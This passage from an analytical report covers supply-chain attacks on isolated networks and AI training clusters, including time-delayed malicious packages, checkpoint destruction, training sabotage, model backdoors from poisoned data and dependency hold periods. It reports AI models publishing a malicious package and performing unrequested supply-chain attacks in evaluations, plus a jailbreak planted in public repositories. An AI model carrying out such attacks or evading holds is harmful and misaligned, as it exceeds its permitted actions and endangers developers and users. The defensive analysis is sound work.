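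Ukraine's cyber police confirmed that NotPetya had affected more than 2,000 companies in Ukraine alone. That figure does not measure how much each company lost.

### The same update on an isolated network

If a company had carried the 22 June update on a disk into an isolated network of Windows computers, the backdoor would have run and checked for commands every two minutes without receiving any. The air gap would have stopped NotPetya on 27 June, but only because the attackers had chosen to deliver it by a command to the backdoor.

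If the attackers had put NotPetya in the update itself, one installation would have been enough for it to spread as far as file sharing and unpatched flaws allowed. An isolated network might have fared worse than a connected one, because its administrators may have been slower to bring in security fixes. A contractor who plugged in an infected laptop could have caused the same damage without any update.

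By sending NotPetya on command instead of including it in the update, the attackers could choose when to strike and hit every connected customer within hours. If the update had contained the malware and started it immediately, the first customers to install it would have alerted everyone else. A start date written into the code avoids that problem and needs no connection.

### Packages with trigger dates in 2027 and 2028

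NuGet is the main public repository for software built on .NET, Microsoft's programming platform. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) describes nine malicious packages that an account called shanhai666 published in 2023 and 2024, along with three harmless ones. Pandya works for Socket, which sells tools for detecting malicious packages. Eight of the malicious packages help programs use databases. The ninth, Sharp7Extend, communicates with Siemens S7 controllers, small computers that run industrial machinery.

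| Package | When the malicious code acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| One SQL Server package | From 8 August 2027 | Ends the program on about one database query in five |
| Packages for PostgreSQL, SQLite and other SQL Server users | From 29 November 2028 | The same |
| Sharp7Extend | From installation until 6 June 2028 | Ends the program on about one controller operation in five |
| Sharp7Extend | From 30 to 90 minutes after the program starts, with no end date | Makes about four in five writes to the controller fail without an error |

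The code Pandya quotes confirms these dates. A program that makes 100 queries a minute would run for about three seconds on average after the trigger date.

The nine packages were downloaded 9,488 times in total, though this doesn't show how many copies are in use. Pandya names no victims. Socket reported the packages to NuGet on 5 November 2025, and they were still available when it published its findings the next day. NuGet has since removed them, according to SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages*. A mirror that copied them before the removal may still hold them.

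An air gap would not affect any of this. The packages install normally, the malicious code reads the date from the machine's own clock, and the damage happens on that machine. This is the first time in these cases that the answer to all three questions, on entry, execution and effect, is yes.

### Why a test would probably have missed them

The database packages work normally until their trigger dates, so an operator who tested one before importing it would have found no fault. Each contains about 20 malicious lines among thousands of useful ones. To see the crashes, the operator would have had to set the test machine's clock forward by several years, which few people would think to do for a database library.

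The same precaution would have hidden the crashes in Sharp7Extend, because they stop in June 2028. With the correct date, a test that connected to a controller would probably have crashed within the first few operations, though the tester might have blamed a bad cable. Pandya says the delay gets the package through initial testing, but this is more convincing for the failed writes than for the crashes. The failed writes are harder to notice because they begin only after half an hour or more and the program reports success, so the tester would have had to read each value back from the controller.

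A reviewer who read the code would have had a better chance. A database library has no obvious reason to compare today's date with one in 2028 and then shut down the program that uses it. An automated search for date checks could help find such lines, but it would also flag many legitimate ones, such as checks for expired licences.

### Destroyed checkpoints

A training run for a large AI model regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model that let the run resume after a failure. Malicious code that deleted them could damage an AI developer much as NotPetya damaged the companies it reached.

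The security levels that developers use come from RAND (2024), which covers only the theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. It describes integrity (protection from tampering) and availability as important but outside its scope, so the levels were not designed mainly around updates that do damage without outside contact. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes Security Level 5 facilities with one-way data diodes that also protect integrity, but these facilities are for running finished models. Such a facility can probably change its software much less often than a cluster where researchers train new models.

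It is well demonstrated that malicious code can destroy files without outside help, but there seems to be no public case of an attacker destroying a frontier model's checkpoints. The loss would depend on the backups. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. If an attacker had destroyed every copy near the end of one of those runs, the developer would have lost most of that money and months of work, but an intact copy from the day before would have limited the loss to a day of training. That copy has to be somewhere the training jobs cannot write to, because malicious code in a training library has the same access as the job that loads it.

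The damage could also spread beyond one job. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, machines in a training cluster exchange so much data that segmenting the network or inspecting its traffic is less useful. The report also warns that a compromise of the management systems, which control the machines and their firmware, can cascade across a cluster. It bases this argument on how clusters are built, not on an observed attack.

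### Silently altered training runs

SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) analyses malware from 2005 that altered certain high-precision programs as the computer read them from disk, so that they kept working but produced slightly wrong results. The malware copied itself to other machines on the network, which would have made a whole facility produce the same wrong answer. Repeating a calculation on another computer there would have seemed to confirm the result, but checking it on a separate system would have exposed the error.

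The malware's search patterns best match three engineering and simulation programs. Public reports have connected one of them, LS-DYNA, with Iranian research relevant to nuclear weapons. Schneier (2026) writes in *Fast16 Malware* that the malware was used against Iran and is probably American. SentinelLABS has not identified all the programs the malware was meant to alter, and neither SentinelLABS nor Schneier identifies a specific calculation that it spoiled. The malware spread as a worm, not in an update, so it is evidence only of what such code can do once inside.

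Training a model is also a long calculation, so altered arithmetic could make the resulting model worse. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) call this model sabotage in *AI Integrity*. They consider it fairly easy to detect with performance monitoring and benchmarks. They also think such attacks are unlikely at current levels of capability because AI is not yet essential to weapons development, though they expect this could change soon.

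The point about detection is convincing for a badly damaged model, but less so for one that is only a few percent worse, because nobody knows in advance exactly how good a new model should be. Developers can estimate this from smaller training runs, but if those runs used the same compromised library, the estimate could contain the same error. An operator could repeat part of a run with software from a separate source, but large parallel calculations often differ slightly between runs even without tampering, so a small deliberate error might go unnoticed.

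### Malicious behaviour in a released model

If malicious code has altered a model, the developer itself takes the altered model out of the isolated network at release, with all the required approvals. Unlike spies, who have to get stolen information out, the attackers don't need their own connection out of the network.

Banerjee and Aarne use the term "model subversion" for attacks that make the model itself serve the attacker's interests. The least sophisticated form they describe is a systematic political bias. A more sophisticated form is a basic backdoor, in which a trigger phrase makes the model misbehave, for example by writing insecure code. They cite research by the AI company Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number needed hardly changed with model size. Help Net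 Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports the argument that this makes poisoning a cheap way to sabotage a rival country's AI.

The experiments don't fully support that argument. The largest model tested takes up about 26 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while RAND assumes that frontier models take up terabytes. The poison also arrived in the training data, not in a software package. A malicious package with write access to the training data could presumably add a few hundred poisoned documents after screening, but nobody seems to have demonstrated this in a real cluster.

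Banerjee and Aarne also describe an attack outside the laboratory, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories in 2025. They say this gave users a way around the safety restrictions of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Their source is an account Pliny co-wrote, so it deserves some caution. If the account is right, an isolated developer that imports public text for training is exposed to the same method.

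A much more ambitious attack would produce a model that pursued the attacker's goals on its own initiative, without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne wrote in 2026 that current models lacked the abilities this would require but might develop them in the near future.

There is firmer evidence from conventional software that a compromised environment can contaminate what it produces, because the SUNSPOT malware inserted malicious code into Orion on SolarWinds' build machines. Developers who build programs or container images inside an isolated cluster and release them later run the same risk.

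### What the attacker cannot see

An attacker who can't communicate with the code has to get everything right in advance. The makers of fast16 wrote 101 rules for recognising and changing specific machine code, and targeted only programs built with a certain Intel compiler. If the target had switched to another compiler, the malware would have skipped the new version of the program, and the attackers would not have learned this from the malware.

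The M.E.Doc attack shows that feedback can matter even to attackers with a working connection. On 18 May 2017, six weeks before NotPetya, the M.E.Doc attackers used their backdoor to send out different ransomware, which infected few machines. ESET suggests that they did not expect a clean M.E.Doc update released the day before, which had removed the backdoor from most customers' computers. They put the backdoor into another update in June and tried again. On an isolated network, they would not have known whether the backdoor was still installed.

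They would also have had no direct way to repair a mistake. Sharp7Extend tries to read a start date for its failed writes from a setting the package doesn't include, so it always falls back on the delay of 30 to 90 minutes. Pandya thinks the missing setting is a disguise, but the package's author may have forgotten it. If so, every copy already inside an isolated network will keep the mistake until someone replaces that copy.

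Attackers who still control the upstream can get around some of this. Jia Tan learned from connected users' public bug reports that the first xz backdoor caused errors, and corrected them in the next release. An isolated mirror would have received the correction with its next import. Staff of an isolated network give attackers the same kind of help if they post an error message on a public forum. Attackers with access to a released model can also type in the trigger phrase to see whether it works.

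Attackers who use a public package face another difficulty because it also runs on thousands of connected machines, where a payload that acts too early or too widely will attract attention. NotPetya reached organisations with no obvious connection to Ukraine, and the attack exposed the backdoor. Cisco Talos considers that a significant loss for the attackers, who gave up a way into most Ukrainian businesses. To avoid such exposure, attackers have to make the code recognise its target, so they need to know what sets the target apart.

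A good deal of that information is public. Guo and Tomlinson note that AI data centres take much of their design from scientific supercomputers, and their draft names the programs such centres usually run. Most of these are free to download, so an attacker can build a small imitation of the cluster and test the code there. That replaces some of the missing feedback, but the imitation can't reproduce the developer's private code, exact versions, backup arrangements or monitoring.

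Secrets of that kind can leak. RAND considers a model's architecture harder to protect than its weights, because it is small enough for an engineer to remember and many employees need to know it. RAND later reported that technical know-how is very hard to contain because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. But leaked details go out of date, so a payload set to act years later may run on software its author never saw.

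How much an attacker needs to know depends on the damage they intend. They need to know almost nothing about the cluster to write code that deletes every file it can reach, but staff will notice at once and can restore the files if they have protected backups. Slightly altering a training run without crashing it takes detailed knowledge of software that changes every few weeks.

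## Waiting before import

Most of the malicious packages in the earlier cases disappeared from the public repository once somebody recognised them, often within hours. An isolated mirror usually runs days or weeks behind that repository, but this lag may not protect it, because each import can include brand-new versions. If the staging machine copies PyPI every Sunday night, the mirror is six days out of date by Saturday, yet Sunday's copy can include a version that an attacker published ten minutes earlier. A hold period would keep that version out, however rarely the imports happen.

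### Woodruff's ten attacks

William Woodruff, who had defended PyPI's attestations after the Ultralytics attack, argued in a November 2025 blog post for hold periods, which he called dependency cooldowns. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that he examined ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025, including those on xz-utils, Ultralytics and the JavaScript packages chalk and debug.

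Woodruff defined the attacker's window of opportunity as the period in which an attack could harm users, excluding preparation. Preparation could take weeks or months, but the window usually lasted hours or days. The window for the xz attack lasted about five weeks, although Jia Tan had sent the first patch more than two years before the malicious release.

Eight of the ten attacks had windows shorter than a week, according to Woodruff's post, which insanitybit (2025) quotes and then criticises in *on dependency cooldowns*. A 14-day hold would have stopped all but one of the attacks, and the exception must be xz. Woodruff estimated "an 80-90% reduction in exposure" from a technique he called free and easy.

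Ten cases can't support so precise a figure. Woodruff picked them because they were prominent, and even in a random sample, eight out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 44% to 97%. In the online discussion of the post, yossarian's *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (yossarian is Woodruff's screen name), a participant pointed out that the data came from a time when few people used holds, so attackers had no reason to plan for them. Someone who appears to be Woodruff accepted the point in a reply and described the figure as an observation about the past, not a permanent rate.

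### Larger samples

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) has the most careful count so far. It reconstructs 12 incidents on npm and PyPI between 2018 and 2026 in which the attacker used a maintainer's stolen account or publishing token. A strict one-day hold would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases in these incidents. The registries no longer serve the files, so Santos-Grueiro took the removal times from advisories and incident reports, and inferred some values.

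GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents over the same years and says a hold could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious versions. GitHub owns npm and was announcing a new default in its own update tool, but its examples agree with other accounts. For instance, the malicious versions of chalk and debug were available for about two hours. The samples share some incidents, so they don't independently confirm one another.

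All these counts leave out undiscovered attacks. A malicious package still on PyPI today has no end date and appears in no study, so the real windows must be longer overall than the measured ones, by an unknown amount. The NuGet packages set to trigger in 2027 and 2028 stayed available until November 2025, at least ten months after their publication, and were found only because a security company examined them.

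The samples also consist mostly of attacks on anyone who installed a package. Google's threat analysts judge that tampering with a vendor's source code or update system remains rare, and that the few cases from 2025 and early 2026 were mainly espionage against deliberately limited targets. The owner of a secret AI cluster has more reason to fear spies than thieves collecting passwords in bulk, but the evidence for short windows comes mainly from the thieves' attacks.

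### The chance of capturing a malicious version

The protection from a given schedule can be worked out with simple arithmetic. Let w be the exposure window, T the time between imports and h the hold period. An import can admit the malicious version only while that version is older than h and still available, which leaves a period of w − h, or none at all if the hold is at least as long as the window. If imports happen every T days and the attack starts at a random point in that cycle, the chance that an import falls within the period is

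P = max(0, w − h) / T, with a maximum of 1.

Ultralytics 8.3.41 was available for 12.4 hours, so a weekly import with no hold had about a 7% chance (12.4 of 168 hours) of copying it. The table gives the results for five cases.

| Malicious version | Exposure window | Daily import, no hold | Weekly import, no hold | Weekly import, seven-day hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | About 3 hours | 12.5% | 1.8% | 0 |
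| Ultralytics 8.3.41 | 12.4 hours | 52% | 7.4% | 0 |
| torchtriton | About 5 days | 100% | 71% | 0 |
| xz 5.6.0 | About 34 days | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SolarWinds Orion | About 9 months | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If LiteLLM's own estimate of 40 minutes is right, the weekly figure for it falls to 0.4%.

The formula assumes that the copy is instantaneous, that it includes every available version, and that nothing else in the import procedure stops the malicious one. It also assumes that the timing of malicious releases is unrelated to the import schedule, but the two may coincide even if attackers don't plan it. The false torchtriton appeared on Christmas Day and the second pair of Ultralytics versions on a Saturday, when fewer people were at work to notice. An operator who always imports at the weekend, because the cluster is quiet then, could have a higher chance of copying a malicious version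 than the formula gives.

The small chance of importing a compromised version also adds up over repeated attacks. If ten attacks a year hit packages on the mirror, each with a window like that of 8.3.41, weekly imports without a hold would have about a 54% chance of bringing in at least one compromised version that year. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages* (2026) puts the rate of newsworthy attacks through third-party packages at one or two a month, though no single mirror needs all the packages involved.

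After the mirror copies a malicious release, somebody inside the network still has to request the package before it is installed. If people there already use the package, the next person to install it is likely to get the malicious release, because installers normally select the newest version.

### How long to hold, and from what date

Hold periods range from hours to weeks. CISA has advised developers to wait at least three hours before updating, according to Risky Bulletin's *rubygems adds dependency cooldowns to counter supply chain attacks*. A three-hour wait would have kept out LiteLLM 1.82.7 by one minute, if NHS Digital's time for PyPI's block is right. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, now waits three days by default. Nesbitt (2026) reports in *package managers need to cool down* that Snyk's automatic upgrades wait a fixed 21 days.

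Of the five cases in the table, a one-day hold stops two, and a hold of seven or 21 days stops three. The operator would have had to wait about five weeks to exclude xz and almost nine months to exclude Orion.

The operator can set the hold on the staging machine without special software, because pip, uv and npm all now accept a minimum release age. Some of these settings allow exceptions. Santos-Grueiro notes that the JavaScript installer pnpm has had a one-day hold by default since version 11, but lets a younger release through if no older one satisfies the request. A mirror needs the strict setting, which refuses the younger release even then.

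A release's age also depends on which date the software reads. Dependabot dates code that GitHub Actions uses by its underlying commit. Nesbitt warns that code committed 100 days ago and released yesterday therefore passes a seven-day hold. The attackers who rewrote Trivy's tags exploited a related weakness by pointing old labels to new code. Operators can avoid both problems by recording each file's hash when the staging machine first receives it and counting the hold from that day. If a file changes but keeps its name, the count starts again.

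### Withdrawn versions that stay in the mirror

A mirror that never deletes files keeps serving a malicious version after PyPI removes it. A delayed import checks whether the version is still available only at the moment of import, so it doesn't catch a later removal.

Copies of compromised packages can also remain on connected systems after the originals are removed. The infected xz images on Docker Hub are one example. Xygeni, a security vendor, reports another from November 2025, when an automatic process copied npm packages infected by the second Shai-Hulud worm into Maven Central, the main repository for Java. Java developers who had never used npm could then receive them.

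Suppose a careful operator imports weekly and, at each import, removes whatever upstream has withdrawn. If an import captures the March version of LiteLLM, which PyPI blocked within three hours, the mirror keeps serving it until the next import a week later. People inside can install it for 56 times as long as people outside could.

The mirror's lag alone doesn't reduce the average time a malicious version is available inside. A 1.8% chance of seven days' exposure averages out at three hours, the same as on the public repository. This holds for any import interval T and any window w, because the expected number of imports that catch the version is w/T and each adds T days of exposure. Importing monthly instead of weekly makes a capture about four times less likely and about four times longer. A hold of h days reduces the average exposure to w − h, or to zero if the hold is at least as long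 as the window. If the operator never removes anything, a captured version stays available indefinitely.

Staff could carry in a list of withdrawn packages every day, without waiting for the next batch of packages. GitHub's advisory database listed more than 6,500 malicious npm packages in the year to May 2026, about 125 a week, and a list of that size is a small text file. Importing it is also fairly safe, because someone who tampered with it could block a good package or hide a bad one but couldn't add code to the mirror.

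Automatic deletion would be a mistake, though, because packages also disappear for innocent reasons. npm lets authors withdraw a package within 72 hours of release (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026, *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*). In March, PyPI blocked every version of LiteLLM, including the clean ones. An operator who automatically deleted them all would have broken every project that depended on LiteLLM. It is safer to quarantine a file until somebody has read the reason for its removal.

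Removing a file from the mirror also doesn't remove it from machines that have already installed it, or from container images built with it. To find them, the operator needs a record of which machine fetched which version.

### Late security fixes

A hold delays good releases as much as bad ones. With weekly imports and no hold, a security fix reaches the mirror after three and a half days on average and seven at most. A seven-day hold raises the average to ten and a half days and the maximum to fourteen.

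How much a delayed fix matters depends on the risk of attack during the wait. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) finds a median of about 71 months between the first release of a vulnerable npm version and the publication of an advisory about it. The danger rises sharply on the day of disclosure, so waiting another week after that matters more than its small share of the total time suggests. One reader of Brockmeier's article argues that language models now make it quick to work out what a fix repairs and write an attack. Another replies that most reported flaws don't matter in his organisation, because other components already block the attack. An isolated network is closer to the second reader's position, since an outsider can't probe it.

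Most tools let security fixes skip the hold, so an attacker could try to pass off a malicious release as a fix. insanitybit describes how an attacker who controls a package could publish a malicious version and then have a vulnerability registered against the previous one, so that people hurry to upgrade. On GitHub a maintainer has to approve an advisory, but an attacker who has taken over the maintainer's account can do that. One of Brockmeier's readers points out that a registered vulnerability draws attention to the release, which most attackers would prefer to avoid. In the Ultralytics case, the real maintainers published an infected "fix" without intending to deceive anyone.

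An operator might therefore exempt a fix only if its evidence of origin is at least as strong as that of the package's earlier releases. pnpm has offered such a rule since November 2025, and Santos-Grueiro tried it on the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages. Sixteen failed to install, 14 of them because of one genuine security fix, semver 6.3.1, which somebody had published by hand for users of an older series. The rule also flagged 17 malicious releases in the reconstructed incidents, but the attackers could have got 15 of them past it by adding the missing evidence.

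Semgrep lets its developers decide when to skip its seven-day hold. That is reasonable for a company with ordinary internet access, but in an isolated network one developer's exception puts the file on a mirror that everyone uses. The operator of an isolated network would do better to review each urgent fix before importing it. A security fix is often a small change, so reading the difference from the previous version may take an hour, and the operator can skip that review if nobody inside the network can reach the flaw.

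### Attackers who wait longer

If many people wait seven days before importing a release, an attacker can write code that does nothing for eight. Datadog recommends holds in *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) but expects patient attackers to do this. ActiveState, which sells an alternative, predicts in *beyond dependency cooldowns* that attackers will do it routinely once holds are widespread.

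Some attackers already wait much longer than a week. SUNBURST stayed inactive for about two weeks after installation. According to Cuttlesoft's *four supply chain attacks in three weeks is not a coincidence* (2026), somebody bought more than 30 WordPress plugins, added a backdoor to them and left it dormant for eight months. Cuttlesoft is a software consultancy and gives little detail, so the case needs better evidence, but the attack it describes is not technically difficult.

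Victims can't notice an attack while the malicious code is dormant. People who read or scan new releases may still find the code, because it is in the file from the first day. One participant in the discussion of Woodruff's post imagined a contest in which scanners run packages with a false clock and attackers look for ways to learn the real time.

Waiting is also risky for an attacker who got in with a stolen credential, because each extra day makes it more likely that the real maintainer will notice a release nobody on the project made. An attacker who wants to harvest passwords quickly has good reason not to wait. Another month matters very little to an attacker who has become a maintainer, as Jia Tan did, or who controls a vendor's build system.

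A hold can stop some attacks that compromise a build system, although GitHub lists these with dormant backdoors and sabotage by maintainers as attacks that a hold does little against. The attackers compromised the build process at both Ultralytics and TanStack, and a one-day hold would have stopped both attacks. A hold of any practical length would not have stopped Orion's altered updates, because SUNBURST was hard to notice regardless of where the attackers had inserted it.

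Debian's hold on new package versions failed to stop xz 5.6.0. Nesbitt explains that a new version normally spends two to ten days in Debian's unstable branch before it moves to testing. xz 5.6.0 moved after eight days, when nobody yet suspected it.

### If everybody waits

A hold works only if somebody finds the malicious code before the hold ends. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that people who wait are using everyone else as "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers". By this argument, if everyone waited a week, the code would be discovered a week later.

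Woodruff accepts that waiting is a form of free-riding, but says security companies do the work of finding malware and have a commercial interest in finding it first. In a discussion of Paterson's essay, started by carlana under the same title, Woodruff wrote that scanning companies, not victims, had detected the attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM. This claim can be checked against the earlier cases.

| Attack | Who noticed it | Did somebody have to run it first? |
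|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds Orion | FireEye, while investigating a break-in at its own company | Yes |
| torchtriton | Unclear; the uploader claims to have reported it | Unclear |
| xz-utils | Freund, because of slow logins and memory errors | Yes |
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 | Google Colab users whom Colab had blocked for mining | Yes |
| NuGet packages with trigger dates | Socket, a security company | No |
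| LiteLLM 1.82.8 | A FutureSearch engineer whose computer froze | Yes |
| TanStack | An outside researcher, within 26 minutes | Apparently not |

Woodruff seems to be wrong about LiteLLM, though a scanner might have found the compromise soon after FutureSearch did. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* describes another victim that also noticed the infection through unusual system load, not its monitoring. In four of the seven cases, the discovery depended on somebody who had run the code, so the objection is stronger than Woodruff allows.

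His case is stronger for conspicuous attacks. When the second Shai-Hulud worm appeared, the security company Panther's scanner analysed the first infected package about 19 minutes after its publication, according to the company's *a data driven analysis of the sha1 hulud 2.0 campaign*. Socket's discovery also didn't depend on anyone being compromised first, but it came too late for any ordinary hold to have helped.

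It will be a long time before every project waits to install new releases. Tanaka and colleagues studied 1,462 popular GitHub projects that use Dependabot and found that only 135, about 9%, had adopted its hold on new releases by the end of April 2026. Datadog found that half of the organisations it examined had used at least one package within a day of its release. More projects may wait now that Dependabot holds new releases for three days by default. Even if every project waited, their holds would differ in length, so a few would install a new version before the rest.

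The operator of an isolated network can wait without much effect on any of this, because a handful of secret clusters account for a tiny share of new-release installs. Paterson's own remedy would also help such an operator. He wants repositories to hold each new release in a public queue for some days, so that scanners and maintainers can examine it before ordinary users get it. In *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*, quad prefers to release new versions to a few users at a time. Brockmeier reported in April 2026 that repositories such as PyPI had announced no plans for queues. His readers pointed out that urgent fixes would need a way to skip the queue, which brings back the problem of false fixes.

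### Automated attacks

Automation has already made attacks faster. Panther counted 746 infected packages in about 14 hours during the second Shai-Hulud attack. This speed doesn't hurt a mirror that waits before importing packages, because a worm that infects hundreds of packages in a day is conspicuous and the scanners that look for it are also automated.

AI systems can now carry out such attacks themselves. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Mythos 5 had put a malicious package on PyPI during a misconfigured security evaluation, and that the package ran on 15 systems (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September, Britain's AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested in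 29.2% of simulated runs (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026).

Neither result shows how long a package from a capable AI attacker would stay unnoticed. There is some reason to expect a longer time. The xz, Ultralytics and LiteLLM attacks were all discovered because the code slowed or overloaded somebody's machine. An attacker who tested the code more thoroughly might have avoided that, and AI makes thorough testing easier. Defenders can also use AI to read every new release, which would shorten the time, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

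AI also affects how quickly new package versions get installed. In GitGuardian's LiteLLM case, a coding agent updated a project's list of exact versions on its own, which brought in the malware. An agent inside an isolated network can reach only the mirror, so it can't get around a hold the operator applied before the transfer. An agent on the staging machine could get around the hold unless it is enforced somewhere the agent can't change.

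With weekly imports, a seven-day hold reduces the chance of capture to zero for any window up to seven days. But the chance rises quickly for longer windows, to 14% at eight days and 100% at fourteen.
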